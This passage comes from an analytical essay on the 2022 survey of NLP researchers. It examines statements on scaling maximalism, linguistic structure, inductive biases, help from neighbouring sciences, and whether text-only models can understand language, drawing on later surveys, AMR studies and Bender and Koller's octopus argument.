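GPT-3 and PaLM looked like the next example. By 2022 enthusiasts also had a formula. When developers increase a transformer's parameters, data and computation in the right ratios, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, the model gets better at predicting text smoothly, according to a power law. In its simplest form the law is

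L = k × C^(−b)

where L is the model's prediction error, C is the computation, and k and b are constants that researchers estimate from models of several sizes. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.05. Then every tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the computation.

The same curve can encourage or discourage people. To an enthusiast, it shows a return that a company can calculate before spending the money. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind wrote that a broadly capable agent "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters". *Position* (2026) quotes that sentence and accepts that scaling works, but treats the shrinking gains as a bottleneck and recommends building systems of AI agents instead.

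A sceptic could also object that the law describes only how well a model predicts text. A lower error doesn't guarantee success at any particular task, and GPT-3 still did worse than specially trained systems on some tasks.

### Taking statement 2-1 apart

Statement 2-1 in the survey is that, given the computing power and data that "could come to exist this century", larger versions of "established existing techniques" would be sufficient to solve any important problem in NLP, at least for practical purposes.

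The phrase "this century" mostly made the survey's claim about scaling easier to accept. If the computation that a dollar buys doubled every two years from 2022 to 2100, it would grow about 550 billion times, so a respondent could agree without believing that scaling would be affordable soon. But cheaper computers don't produce more writing in a language with a few thousand speakers. Someone who considered translation for such languages important, and thought the data would never exist, had a reason to disagree.

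"Established existing techniques" means those established by the spring of 2022, when the transformer was only five years old. A researcher who expected progress to come almost entirely from scaling, but with the help of one more invention like the transformer before 2100, had to disagree with the statement.

The word "sufficient" has a similar effect, because many people who credit scale with most of NLP's progress would still expect something else to contribute, such as better ways to choose training data.

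"Any important" is the hardest condition, because a single exception makes the statement false. Suppose a respondent counts ten problems in NLP as important and is 90% sure that scale will solve each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that scale solves all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This respondent believes strongly in scaling but should still mark "disagree". The DeepMind researchers had claimed only that scaling would produce an agent capable of "a large number of tasks".

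The word "practically" softens all this a little, since a system could count as solving translation while still making the occasional mistake.

Michael and colleagues describe statement 2-1 as "a strong version of the Bitter Lesson". A reader could accept everything in Sutton's essay and still reject the statement, because Sutton expects breakthroughs to come from new methods that use computation well, while the statement holds that existing techniques will be enough. For example, the speech researchers of the 1970s who bet on statistical models were right that computation would beat hand-built knowledge. They would have been wrong to claim that their existing techniques would be sufficient, because deep learning replaced those techniques.

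### What the 17% and the 72% were answering

Given this wording, the 17% agreement is less surprising than respondents' prediction of 47% makes it seem. The result shows that few people who published regularly in NLP held the extreme view, but not how many thought scale would be the main source of progress.

In the survey, 27% of respondents chose "hardware and data scaling" as the likely source of the next decade's most influential advances, second to "problem formulation and task design" at 33%. So a noticeable number of respondents expected more from scale than from anything else but didn't accept that it would be enough.

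Far more respondents agreed with statement 5-1, "Currently, the field focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models." In all, 72% agreed, while the average prediction was 58%. Someone could be confident that scaling works and still agree that it gets too much attention. A professor, for example, might think that companies will build the large models anyway and that universities should work on something else. Respondents who agreed also tended to think that private firms had too much influence and that the carbon footprint of large models was a major concern, so some of the 72% were probably objecting to the environmental impact of scaling or to who controlled it.

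At least about 11% of respondents were happy with the field's priorities without being maximalists, since 28% rejected the complaint that the field focused too much on scale and only 17% accepted maximalism.

In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI. This is compatible with rejecting maximalism, because a significant step need not be sufficient. If we ignore small differences in who opted out of each question, at least 40% of respondents must have seen the models as significant steps while rejecting the claim that scaling would be sufficient. By the same arithmetic, at least 29% saw them as significant steps and thought the field was putting too much effort into scale.

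### Which techniques were established in 2022?

Language models improved greatly after the survey, but their developers did more than make them larger. Whether this progress counts for or against statement 2-1 depends on which of the other methods they used were already "established existing techniques" in May 2022.

Instruction tuning has the best claim. It means further training a language model on instructions and good responses, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. In March 2022, OpenAI published its work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way with the help of human ratings. Anyone following the field closely would have known about it when the survey opened.

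Tool use, in which a model calls on other programs while it works, is a more doubtful case. A March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, mentions calculators and citation indexes among the tools that help systems check facts (AAAI 2025). The report was written by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. OpenAI had let a version of GPT-3 search the web in December 2021, but this was still an experiment. It is debatable whether a language model that sends its arithmetic to a calculator has solved arithmetic by scaling.

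Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model when the steps it writes out lead to a correct answer. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and the Go programs in Sutton's essay used it. But its large-scale use to train language models to reason was not yet established in the spring of 2022. One of the best-known demonstrations, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came in 2025.

Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, for instance to work through many intermediate steps or to compare several attempts. Deep Blue did something similar in 1997 when it searched through possible chess moves. Language models in 2022 could already write out steps when prompted, but developers did not yet routinely use large amounts of computation on a single answer.

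On a broad reading, all of this is scaling. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses routes from human-level AI to systems far beyond it, credits the recent success of AI to ever larger models, data and computation, "lately also at test-time". Sutton's essay also supports this reading, because it names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. A supporter of statement 2-1 could say that since 2022 engineers have only applied more computation to ideas that already existed.

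On a narrow reading, the established technique was to train a transformer to predict text and then prompt or fine-tune it, and the rest is new. Michael and colleagues leaned towards this reading in their 2023 version, where they gave Constitutional AI, in which developers guide a model's behaviour with principles written in plain English, as an example of a new technique. One principle is to prefer the response most like what a wise and peaceful person such as Martin Luther King or Gandhi might say. AAAI's panel remarked that even five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea.

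The narrow reading fits the wording better, at least for reasoning. The organisers used both "established" and "existing", and a technique can exist as an idea for decades without being an established way to solve problems in NLP. The broad reading also makes the statement very hard to refute, because a supporter can trace almost any new method back to search or learning.

Even so, the arrival of new techniques doesn't refute the statement on either reading, because the claim was that the old techniques would be *sufficient*. A company that can get the same improvement from a new training method for a million dollars, or from a larger model for a billion, will choose the new method. That choice shows which method costs less today, but not what a larger model could do with the resources of 2080.

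Multi-agent systems are similarly hard to classify. *From AGI to ASI* uses the term "naive scaling" for running more copies of the same system. This would not make any single copy more intelligent, but the copies could staff large organisations that achieve much more together. *Position* treats systems of agents as the way around the limits of scaling one model. Success by such a system could therefore count as evidence for or against scaling, depending on the definition used.

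### What had improved by 2026, and what hadn't

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a policy report published by the American research institute RAND, discloses that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did the main drafting of its text. The human researchers directed the work, reviewed it, checked the facts and revised the draft. Combining many sources into a long, organised argument is an important application of NLP, and few respondents in 2022 would have trusted GPT-3 with it. The disclosure doesn't specify how much the researchers rewrote, so it is better evidence that the models were useful than that they had solved the problem.

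Researchers have found it hard to remove the factual errors that make fact-checking necessary. AAAI's panel called the effort to make systems factual and trustworthy the largest topic in AI research as of March 2025, and reported that most scientists were pessimistic about a solution in the near future. The panel explained that a language model rebuilds facts from bits of information spread across the network instead of looking them up, so the result can be wrong.

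The main remedies the panel describes are further training, often with ratings from thousands of people, and retrieval, in which the system finds relevant documents and answers from them. Retrieval depends on the quality of the documents, and a system searching the whole web may repeat a satirical story as fact. Neither remedy simply makes the model larger, which is evidence that scale alone had not solved the problem by 2025, though statement 2-1 concerns what scaling could achieve by the end of the century.

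Some applications need more than a low error rate. Engineers who check chip designs use formal methods that guarantee a correct result if the starting assumptions hold, whereas language models produce what the panel calls "plausible" reasoning. A larger model might make fewer mistakes, but its answers still wouldn't be guaranteed. Whether this counts against the statement depends on how one reads the word "practically". People don't expect a guarantee from a human translator, so a sufficiently low error rate would be enough for many problems in NLP.

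Progress has also become harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems all score too high for the test to distinguish them. They also warn of contamination, where test questions appear in the training data and inflate scores. A perfect score therefore doesn't prove that a system has solved the underlying problem, although rapid saturation would be hard to explain if systems had stopped improving.

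Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers watch for AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, so they evidently thought in early 2026 that this had not yet happened. *Position*, from May 2026, adds that very few researchers are completely satisfied with any single model, even for coding. But dissatisfaction is weak evidence, since people's expectations rise as the systems improve.

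### Later surveys of researchers

Nobody appears to have asked NLP researchers about statement 2-1 again. The closest later result comes from the survey of 475 respondents that accompanied the AAAI panel's report. About 67% of them worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America.

Respondents rated how likely "scaling up current AI approaches", in the report's phrase, was to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The headline mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches to AI. TechSpot also narrowed the question, describing the doubts as about "adding more computing power and data to current AI models".

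This 76% can't be compared with the 83% who rejected statement 2-1 to show that scepticism fell. The AAAI question was about achieving AGI, while statement 2-1 was about solving problems in NLP. A researcher might expect scaled-up models to handle every important language task and still doubt that they would match people at everything else, such as physical work. The "current approaches" of 2025 also included reinforcement learning for reasoning and the other additions since 2022. The AAAI respondents came from the whole of AI and judged how likely scaling was to succeed, while the NLP respondents agreed or disagreed with a claim about what would be sufficient by 2100.

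The 76% may also represent fewer than the survey's 475 respondents, because AAAI let them choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. If a share in that range chose AGI, the 76% would be based on roughly 150 to 260 people, who had picked the topic because it interested them.

AAAI asked what share of a system's techniques would need to be symbolic, meaning that they follow explicit rules of logic, for it to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, so most evidently didn't expect larger neural networks alone to be enough.

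According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a member of the panel, criticised the "vast investments in scaling" when New Scientist asked him about the results. His complaint is about priorities, so it is closer to statement 5-1 than to 2-1.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey partly modelled on the NLP survey. Between November 2024 and January 2025, it collected 303 complete responses from researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. They were less sceptical about whether "future systems based on a similar technology" would meet their own notion of intelligence.

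"A similar technology" is a much looser condition than "established existing techniques", because it allows new training methods and even new designs, as long as they resemble the old ones. The result suggests that some researchers who were unimpressed by the systems of 2024 expected the same general line of work to succeed eventually. It gives little evidence about whether they expected scale alone to bring that success.

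### What would settle the question

To test statement 2-1, researchers would first have to agree on which problems are important and on a standard for solving each one, such as the error rate of professional translators. They would also have to agree on which techniques to include. A fair choice would be models trained to predict text, tuned on instructions as in early 2022, and given examples in their input.

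The companies that build the largest models are well placed to run the test. They usually train a model to predict text before they apply their newer methods, so they already have the unmodified versions in several sizes. They could tune these by the 2022 recipe and plot the errors on each problem against computation.

The web now contains a great deal of text written by newer models, and a model trained on it could gain the benefits of later techniques by imitation. The statement allows any data that could exist this century, so a supporter might accept such training data, but a strict test would use only text from before the survey.

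Under the power law, the answer depends on how far error must fall. This example uses the invented exponent of 0.05 again and assumes that error on a task falls at the same rate as error in predicting text, which may not be true of real tasks. If a problem required halving the present error, the old techniques would need about a million times more computation. With computation per dollar doubling every two years and spending held constant, they would get there in about 40 years, well before 2100. If a problem required a tenth of the present error, they would need 10^20 times more computation, which would take about 133 years at the same pace. One important problem of that kind would make the statement false, unless spending grew by a factor of hundreds of millions or more by 2100.

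## Linguistic structure, built-in assumptions and help from other sciences

Most respondents doubted that scaling would be enough. The survey asked about three other things NLP might need: explicit linguistic structure, strong assumptions designed by experts, and ideas from linguistics or cognitive science. It also asked whether the field should pay more attention to neighbouring sciences in general.

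### One sentence, with and without a tree

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) discuss the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." The verb has to be "are" because "keys" is plural, even though the closest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

A system with explicit linguistic structure would first run a parser, a program that groups the words into nested phrases:

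[The keys [to the cabinet]] [are [on the table]]

It would then apply a rule that the verb agrees with the main noun of the subject phrase. "Cabinet" sits inside a smaller phrase, so the rule ignores it. The same rule works for a longer subject, such as "the keys to the cabinet in the hall by the stairs". People can inspect the tree and see why the system chose "are". However, if the parser groups the words wrongly, the mistake carries into every later step.

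An end-to-end network maps input directly to output, without explicit information about subjects or phrases. After "The keys to the cabinet", it gives each possible next word a probability, and researchers can check whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". A program that only counts sequences of up to four words can't pass this test, because the span from "keys" to "are" is five words long. According to Futrell and Mahowald, GPT-2 favoured the correct verb form in all but a few sentences of this kind. People asked to produce the verb get it right about 85% of the time.

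The network may have learned something like a tree to do this. That wouldn't fit the survey's statement about linguistic structure, which specified "discrete" representations "grounded in linguistic theory". In a discrete representation, a phrase either is the subject or isn't, whereas whatever GPT-2 learned is spread across many continuously varying numbers.

### What respondents said and what they expected

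| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2: Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 38% | +12 |
| 2-3: Strong inductive biases designed by experts will be necessary for some important problems | 51% | 37% | +14 |
| 2-4: At least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will probably take clear inspiration from linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% | +19 |
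| 5-7: NLP researchers should give more priority to insights and methods from neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% | +29 |

The 2023 paper gives the prediction for statement 2-3 as 31% in the main text and 37% in the charts. The 31% is probably an error, because Michael and colleagues also write that respondents underestimated support for the first three views by 12 to 19 points. The gap for this statement would be 14 points with 37%, but 20 with 31%.

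Statements 2-2 and 2-3 use the word "necessary", so a researcher who finds syntax trees useful should still disagree if some other method could eventually solve the same problems. But a single important problem that can't be solved without them is enough to make the statement true, so a respondent could agree while thinking only of, say, translation for languages with very little written text.

Ignoring small differences in who opted out, at least 33% of respondents must have rejected both scaling maximalism and the view that linguistic structure is necessary, since 83% rejected the first and only 50% accepted the second. These people presumably expected new learning methods, better data or something else to make up for what scaling couldn't do.

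Women were more likely than men to think linguistic structure was necessary (65% against 42%). They also agreed more often with statements 2-3 (62% against 49%) and 2-4 (69% against 57%), though those differences were not statistically significant. Predictions tended to be closer to the men's answers, which might mean that respondents pictured a typical colleague as a man. That can explain only part of the underestimate, because men's agreement with statement 2-4 was still 15 points above the prediction.

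Views on neighbouring sciences differed most clearly by employer, with 85% agreement in academia and 68% in industry. Academics were overrepresented in the sample, which raised the overall figure of 82% slightly. If 30% of the field worked in industry, as Abdalla and colleagues' count of conference authors suggests, agreement would be about 80%. Even in industry, agreement was well above the predicted 53%, and only 11% of respondents correctly predicted that overall agreement would be in the 80–100% range.

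### Where the next decade's advances would come from

Respondents most often chose problem formulation and task design (33%) as the most likely source of the next decade's most influential advances, followed by scaling (27%). Algorithmic improvements in machine learning and better ways of obtaining and labelling data each got just under a fifth, and 3% chose "other".

Respondents made their predictions by ranking the five answers from most popular (1) to least popular (5). Only 12% ranked problem formulation first, and on average it came third.

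A fifth of respondents ranked "other" as the most popular answer, which is implausible when the alternatives are so broad. Michael and colleagues concluded that these people had probably read the scale backwards, so they reversed those rankings, turning 1 into 5, 2 into 4, and so on. Someone who had put "other" first and scaling last was then counted as predicting that scaling would be the most popular answer.

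This correction is reasonable but imperfect. It misses anyone who read the scale backwards but didn't expect "other" to be the least popular answer, and it wrongly flips the rankings of anyone who really thought most colleagues would reject all four options. The organisers also plotted the uncorrected rankings, and the overall trends were the same except for the "other" line.

Michael and colleagues take this result as a sign that many people think researchers should be working on new ways to formulate problems. But respondents were predicting where influential advances would come from, which may differ from what they think researchers should work on. The answer categories also overlap. Instruction tuning, for example, recast hundreds of separate tasks as the single task of following a written request. A respondent could reasonably call that problem formulation, an algorithmic improvement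 or a new way of obtaining data.

### Was the 82% wishful thinking?

Michael and colleagues suggest that the 82% support for drawing more on other sciences may partly reflect wishful thinking. Respondents doubted that scale was enough and thought the field overvalued benchmarks, so they hoped for help from elsewhere, but perhaps few of them knew how to get useful results from it. On this account, NLP researchers don't do more of this work because they lack the knowledge and tools, despite their goodwill towards linguistics and related fields.

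Respondents ticked every subfield that fitted their work of the previous three years. Of the 327, 54 ticked linguistic theories and cognitive modelling and 45 ticked computational social science, so at most 99, fewer than a third, worked in either. Support for drawing on other sciences was therefore far more common than work in these two subfields. The comparison is a little unfair, since someone can use linguistics while working on parsing or evaluation, and human–computer interaction, which the statement mentioned, had no category of its own.

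It was also easy to agree with a statement that favoured "greater priority" without naming anything that should get less, and respondents could endorse it without planning to change anything. Support was lower for more specific statements. At least 21% of respondents wanted more priority for neighbouring sciences but didn't expect them to inspire a leading system by 2030, and at least 32% wanted this but didn't think linguistic structure was necessary.

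That combination needn't be wishful, because a researcher might want sociolinguists to help find out how a system treats speakers of different dialects without expecting them to improve its design. Respondents also weren't agreeing just to be polite, since those who thought linguistic structure was necessary were noticeably more likely to want help from other sciences (a correlation of 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

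Statement 2-4 is a better candidate for wishful thinking. It makes a definite prediction, and 61% agreed with it, although Michael and colleagues thought that even the most-cited systems of 2022 failed to meet its condition. They said they were surprised, as were many respondents.

The work may also be missing because researchers feared unsympathetic reviewers, a fear Michael and colleagues warned about. Respondents thought that only about half of their colleagues wanted more from other sciences, so some who knew how to do the work may have held back. The survey can't separate the two explanations. That would require asking researchers who had tried such projects whether the experiments failed or the reviewers objected.

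### Explicit structure in systems since 2022

Leading language models have become far more fluent since the survey without, as far as outsiders know, using explicit linguistic structure. Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2024), in *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, looked for assumptions about grammar or meaning in the published training procedure of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found none, although some of the training focused on computer code. They write that linguistics is "no longer front and center" in building practical systems. The Llama finding is weaker evidence about systems whose training companies keep private.

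Researchers have also tested whether giving a modern language model linguistic structure helps. Many used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence as a graph. In the graph for "The nurse wants to leave", "want" has one link to "nurse" and another to "leave". "Leave" also links to "nurse", which makes explicit that she is the one who would leave. A researcher can write such a graph as a line of text and add it to the model's input.

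Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025), in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, found that adding the graph often made three small models worse at tasks with short inputs, but it helped with long ones. When Llama 3.1 summarised dialogues, the graph raised the average similarity between its summaries and the reference summaries from 66% to 76%. The graph may help because it condenses a long text, which would matter less for a model that can easily handle the whole text.

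Graph quality also matters. In *SR-LLM* (2025), flawed graphs lowered performance. Graphs checked by a person and a language model brought limited gains in their raw form, but substantial ones when the researchers turned them into descriptions in ordinary language. This suggests that the information in the graphs helps more than the formal notation, which is the subject of statement 2-2.

The most recent study, *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2026), is also the most sceptical. It reports that adding AMR graphs didn't benefit modern models. The researchers also measured how uncertain a model was about the relations in a sentence, such as who did what to whom. Adding the graph reduced this uncertainty no more than adding a control input without the structure, which suggests that the model already got those relations from the words. *Evaluation of Finetuned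 LLMs in AMR Parsing* (2025) found that, with some extra training, general-purpose language models could produce AMR graphs at least as accurately as specialised parsers, so they probably benefit less from being given the graphs.

None of this refutes statement 2-2. The 2026 experiments mostly used models with 8 billion parameters, tested only one kind of graph, and added it when adapting an already trained model. Structure might help more during the original training. And the statement concerns *some* important problem, so even if structure doesn't help with summaries or question answering in English, it could still help with other problems.

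Languages with little text are the best place to look for cases where linguistic knowledge helps. Opitz and colleagues cite work in which linguistic features and dictionaries improved models' performance on such languages. They also describe polysynthetic languages, including some spoken in Canada, in which one long word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. A speech recogniser for these languages that uses words as its basic units will often encounter words that were not in its training data, so its designers need to know how the language forms words.

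In another study they discuss, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book for a language with hardly any presence online and asked them to translate the language. The models had some success, but even the largest did considerably worse than a linguist who had read the same book. This approach uses linguistic knowledge, since a linguist wrote the book. But the book consists of ordinary prose and examples, so a model that learns from it isn't using discrete representations in the sense of statement 2-2. It is easier to find evidence that linguists are needed than evidence that systems need trees and graphs inside them.

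### Built-in assumptions, hard and soft

Past claims that built-in structure was necessary have not held up well. Futrell and Mahowald recall a 2015 review by Martin Everaert and colleagues, who argued that purely statistical methods could never distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without certain built-in formal structures. Later experiments found that neural networks follow many of the rules that govern such questions.

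The example doesn't show that inductive bias is unimportant, because every learning system has some. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to 25 commentaries on their article, Futrell and Mahowald distinguish hard biases from soft ones. A hard bias rules out some grammars, as in one version of universal grammar, where a child only has to set a few switches and the rest of the grammar follows. A soft bias makes some solutions more likely than others without excluding any. Language models have soft biases that happen to suit human languages, such as a tendency to relate words that are close together. In a study they both worked on, every artificial "impossible" language tested was harder for models to learn than English.

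One of their examples shows how a soft bias can have the same effect as a hard one. To turn "The man who is tall can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "can" to the front. A learner who moves the first such verb instead would get "Is the man who tall can swim?" In 2018 Tom McCoy and colleagues found that certain networks learned this kind of wrong rule, based on word order. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on the same sentences with a different, more realistic objective, and their networks learned the correct rule, which depends on how phrases are nested in the sentence.

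A supporter of statement 2-3 could reply that leading models learn from vastly more words than any child hears. Where data are scarce, a stronger bias might still determine whether a model succeeds. It would be less convincing to reply that choosing the training objective is itself expert design, because the statement referred to *strong* biases, with universal grammar and symbolic systems as examples, and a general objective such as predicting text is not one of those.

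The AAAI survey's answers on human-level reasoning suggest that support for symbolic methods also continued after ChatGPT's release. But that question was about AI generally, so it doesn't show how NLP researchers would respond to statement 2-3 today.

### What computational linguists argue now

Opitz and colleagues defend linguistics mainly as a source of expertise for the people who build, test and study systems. They concede that systems can reach high accuracy on some tasks without explicit linguistic knowledge, and that explicit representations have an uncertain future in major applications such as translation.

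Their strongest examples come from evaluation. As models become more fluent, people find it harder to tell good output from bad. One study they cite found that rankings of translation systems were correct only when professional translators, rather than workers recruited online, judged the output. Another used tests built around negation and found that most automatic measures of translation quality didn't properly penalise a translation that reversed a negation, turning "she did not sign" into "she signed".

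They also argue that researchers need the vocabulary of linguistics to describe what happens inside a network. Futrell and Mahowald agree that anyone explaining how a model handles language must use the concepts of linguistic theory "or else reinvent them". They worry that many AI developers have given up on explanations of language that humans can understand, and they partly blame this pessimism for the distance between those developers and the fields of linguistics, cognitive science and even NLP.

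Other linguists doubt that the models tell them much about human language. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues call the models "useless for linguistics" because they are statistical systems trained on strings of words, while human language rests on a mental system that builds hierarchies. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings may still learn hierarchies, just as children who hear only sounds learn grammar. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, adds that judging models by how well they fit one theory of language is "self-serving and unscientific" and would isolate linguists further.

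This debate is mostly about what linguistics can learn from language models and how linguistics can help people understand them. It is therefore closer to statement 5-7, which 82% accepted, than to statement 2-2, on which respondents split evenly. A researcher could accept all of Opitz and colleagues' arguments and still think that no system will ever need a syntax tree.

### How the 2030 prediction stands

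According to statement 2-4, at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will probably take "clear inspiration" from particular, substantial findings of the past 50 years in linguistics or cognitive science. By October 2026 no leading system obviously met that description. A new system could still qualify if only citations made during 2030 count, but little time remains if the statement means total citations, which take a few years to accumulate.

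Whether the prediction comes true depends mostly on what counts as "clear". Michael and colleagues thought that the leading systems of 2022 took little from cognitive science beyond a rough notion of neurons, attention and tokens, all of which are more than 50 years old. But Futrell and Mahowald call the connectionist movement of the 1980s and 1990s the most important forerunner of modern language models. Connectionists were largely cognitive scientists who modelled the mind with neural networks. One of them, Jeffrey Elman, trained a small network in 1990 to predict the next word in simple sentences. If his work counts, the prediction was practically certain to come true, because leading systems already met its condition when respondents read it.

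Reinforcement learning raises the same difficulty. Its pioneers drew on psychologists' studies of how animals learn from reward, and developers now use it to train models to reason. Whether that counts as "clear inspiration" depends on how far back one traces a method and whether one considers animal learning part of cognitive science.

A stricter test would require the developers to name a particular finding published since about 1980, point to a design choice they made because of it, and give some evidence that the system would be worse without that choice. A network that merely resembles a theory would fail, and so would a system that linguists only helped to check once it was finished. The transformer would probably fail too, if Pavlick's recollection of its inventor's remarks is right. A model that used a linguist's account of word formation to handle polysynthetic languages would pass,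 but it would also have to become one of the five most-cited systems.

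## Do language models understand language?

In December 2021, half a year before the survey, Quanta Magazine described the question of whether language models understand what they read and write as increasingly pressing. AI researchers had first tried to program in everything a machine would need to make sense of a news story. They failed because nobody can write down all the unspoken facts and assumptions that a reader relies on. Researchers then trained models to predict words in huge amounts of text. One of these models, GPT-3, wrote prose that was often hard to tell from a person's.

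Three of the survey's statements were about language understanding. Statement 4-1 concerned models trained only on text, 4-2 concerned models that also learn from other data such as images, and 4-3 concerned whether text-only tests can measure understanding.

### The octopus and the reasoning behind it

Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) traces the dispute to a blog post, a response to it, and a Twitter discussion that some call the 2018 Semantics Megathread. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which won a prize at that year's ACL conference, then set out the sceptical case in full. Bender and Koller, who wrote it, thought the success of language models had led to hype, with people too ready to describe the models as "understanding" language.

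Their argument depends on two definitions. Form is anything about language that people can observe, such as marks on paper, sounds, or the bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between a form and the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to achieve by using it. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want you to shut the window, so the intent involves a window, and windows are outside language. If E is the set of all expressions and I the set of all intents, meaning is a set of pairs:

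M ⊆ E × I

To understand an expression is to work out what the speaker intends by it. People do this by combining the conventional meaning of the words with what they know about the speaker and the situation.

A language model's training data contain expressions but not the intents paired with them. Bender and Koller conclude that the model therefore has no way to learn those intents, however good the learning method and however large the data. They compare it to a system trained on a huge amount of Java code without any examples of programs running or their output. Nobody should expect that system to be able to run a program.

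A thought experiment about an octopus illustrates the argument. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is very good at spotting statistical patterns, but it knows no English and has never seen the islands. After a long time it can predict how B will reply to A, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. A notices nothing while they exchange small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, the octopus can reply convincingly with a compliment, although it has no idea what a coconut is. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot help.

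The bear example shows how imitation might fail in an unfamiliar situation. But Bender and Koller also think that the octopus understood nothing during the small talk, when its replies worked, because it was A who made sense of them. If a model gave excellent advice about bears, their prediction about unfamiliar situations would be wrong, but their claim about meaning could still be true.

### The replies

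One objection is that the octopus had too little to learn from. It listened to two people, whereas GPT-3 learned from hundreds of billions of words, which probably included plenty of advice about bears. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea for help on GPT-2 and got useless answers, but later models do much better. This weakens the prediction but doesn't affect the claim about meaning, since additional text is still only form.

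Another reply is that models only seem not to understand because people fail to present questions in a way that suits them. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (Moore, 2022) cites Michael's post as a summary of this view. GPT-3 often did much better on a task after seeing a few examples, which gives the view some support. Moore answers that he is interested in human language understanding, not in any possible kind of understanding.

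Potts, the Stanford linguist who had expected GPT-3 to be a party trick, discussed the question in a blog post in October 2020. According to a later interview, Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, he accepted that the models only process statistics about symbols but did not think this ruled out understanding. By the time of the interview, he thought there was a lot of evidence that models were learning to map words to the concepts people have, which put them "on the road to true understanding". He added that understanding would not make them more trustworthy, since people understand language and are not always trustworthy.

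Potts disagrees with Bender and Koller about what meaning connects words to. If it connects them to concepts, a model could build those concepts internally from patterns in text, but internal concepts are not enough if meaning connects words to a speaker's intentions about the world.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied the problem mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. "Ungrounded" means without any link to things outside the text. Text contains indirect clues to meaning, which they called assertions, such as a line of code stating that two expressions have the same value. The sentence "a dozen is twelve" is a similar clue. They asked whether a learner with access to such clues could emulate meaning, that is, give two expressions the same internal label exactly when they mean the same thing.

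In some languages, a learner can give all expressions with the same value the same label without knowing what the values are. This works if every expression has the same value wherever it appears and the learner can check whether any two expressions are equal. Given a new expression, the learner goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and uses the first one that equals the new expression as its label. "Twelve", "a dozen" and "6 + 6" all get the same label, even though the learner has no idea what a number is.

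The method can fail when the value of an expression depends on its context, as with "here" or "my sister". Suppose two expressions are equal in every context involving numbers up to some unknown limit, and differ beyond it. After a million checks without a difference, the limit might still lie just past the last number checked. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some languages of this kind, no program can work out from such checks which expressions are equal.

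Their learner has an advantage over a real language model because it can query any pair of expressions and always gets a true answer. Real text contains whatever people happened to write, including lies and fiction. The negative result is therefore evidence against the idea that text alone can teach a model everything about meaning. But it only rules out perfect emulation, and people don't understand each other perfectly either. A researcher could accept the proof and still think that a model trained on text could understand a good deal.

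### What statement 4-1 asked

Statement 4-1 was that "some generative model trained only on text" could understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computational resources.

The word "some" means that a single model would make the statement true, even one that does not exist yet or does not resemble GPT-3. "Enough" puts no limit on data or computing power, whereas the statement on scaling allowed only resources that could exist this century. Respondents could choose their own "non-trivial sense" of understanding, as long as it went beyond the way a pocket calculator understands "7 + 5".

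All of this makes the statement easy to accept, even for someone who thought GPT-3 understood nothing. To disagree, a respondent had to believe that no model trained only on text could ever understand language in any non-trivial sense. Bender and Koller believe something very close to that, but it is a strong claim, so the 49% who rejected the statement are more surprising than the 51% who accepted it.

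Michael and colleagues suspect that respondents answered quickly and sometimes replaced a hard question with an easier one. Some of that 49% may have answered whether GPT-3 understands language, which people had been arguing about on Twitter, instead of whether any model ever could.

Summaries of the survey can easily confuse whether a model could understand language with whether existing models do. The Decoder's *Where AI researchers agree* correctly mentioned "enough data and computing power", but it applied the statement to "models like GPT-3" and reported that 49% "see no signs of this", as if respondents had been judging existing models. The organisers encouraged the confusion by saying in their abstract that respondents were split on "whether language models understand language".

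### What respondents answered

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-1: Some model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% | +2 |
| 4-2: Some multimodal model could understand language | 67% | 60% | +7 |
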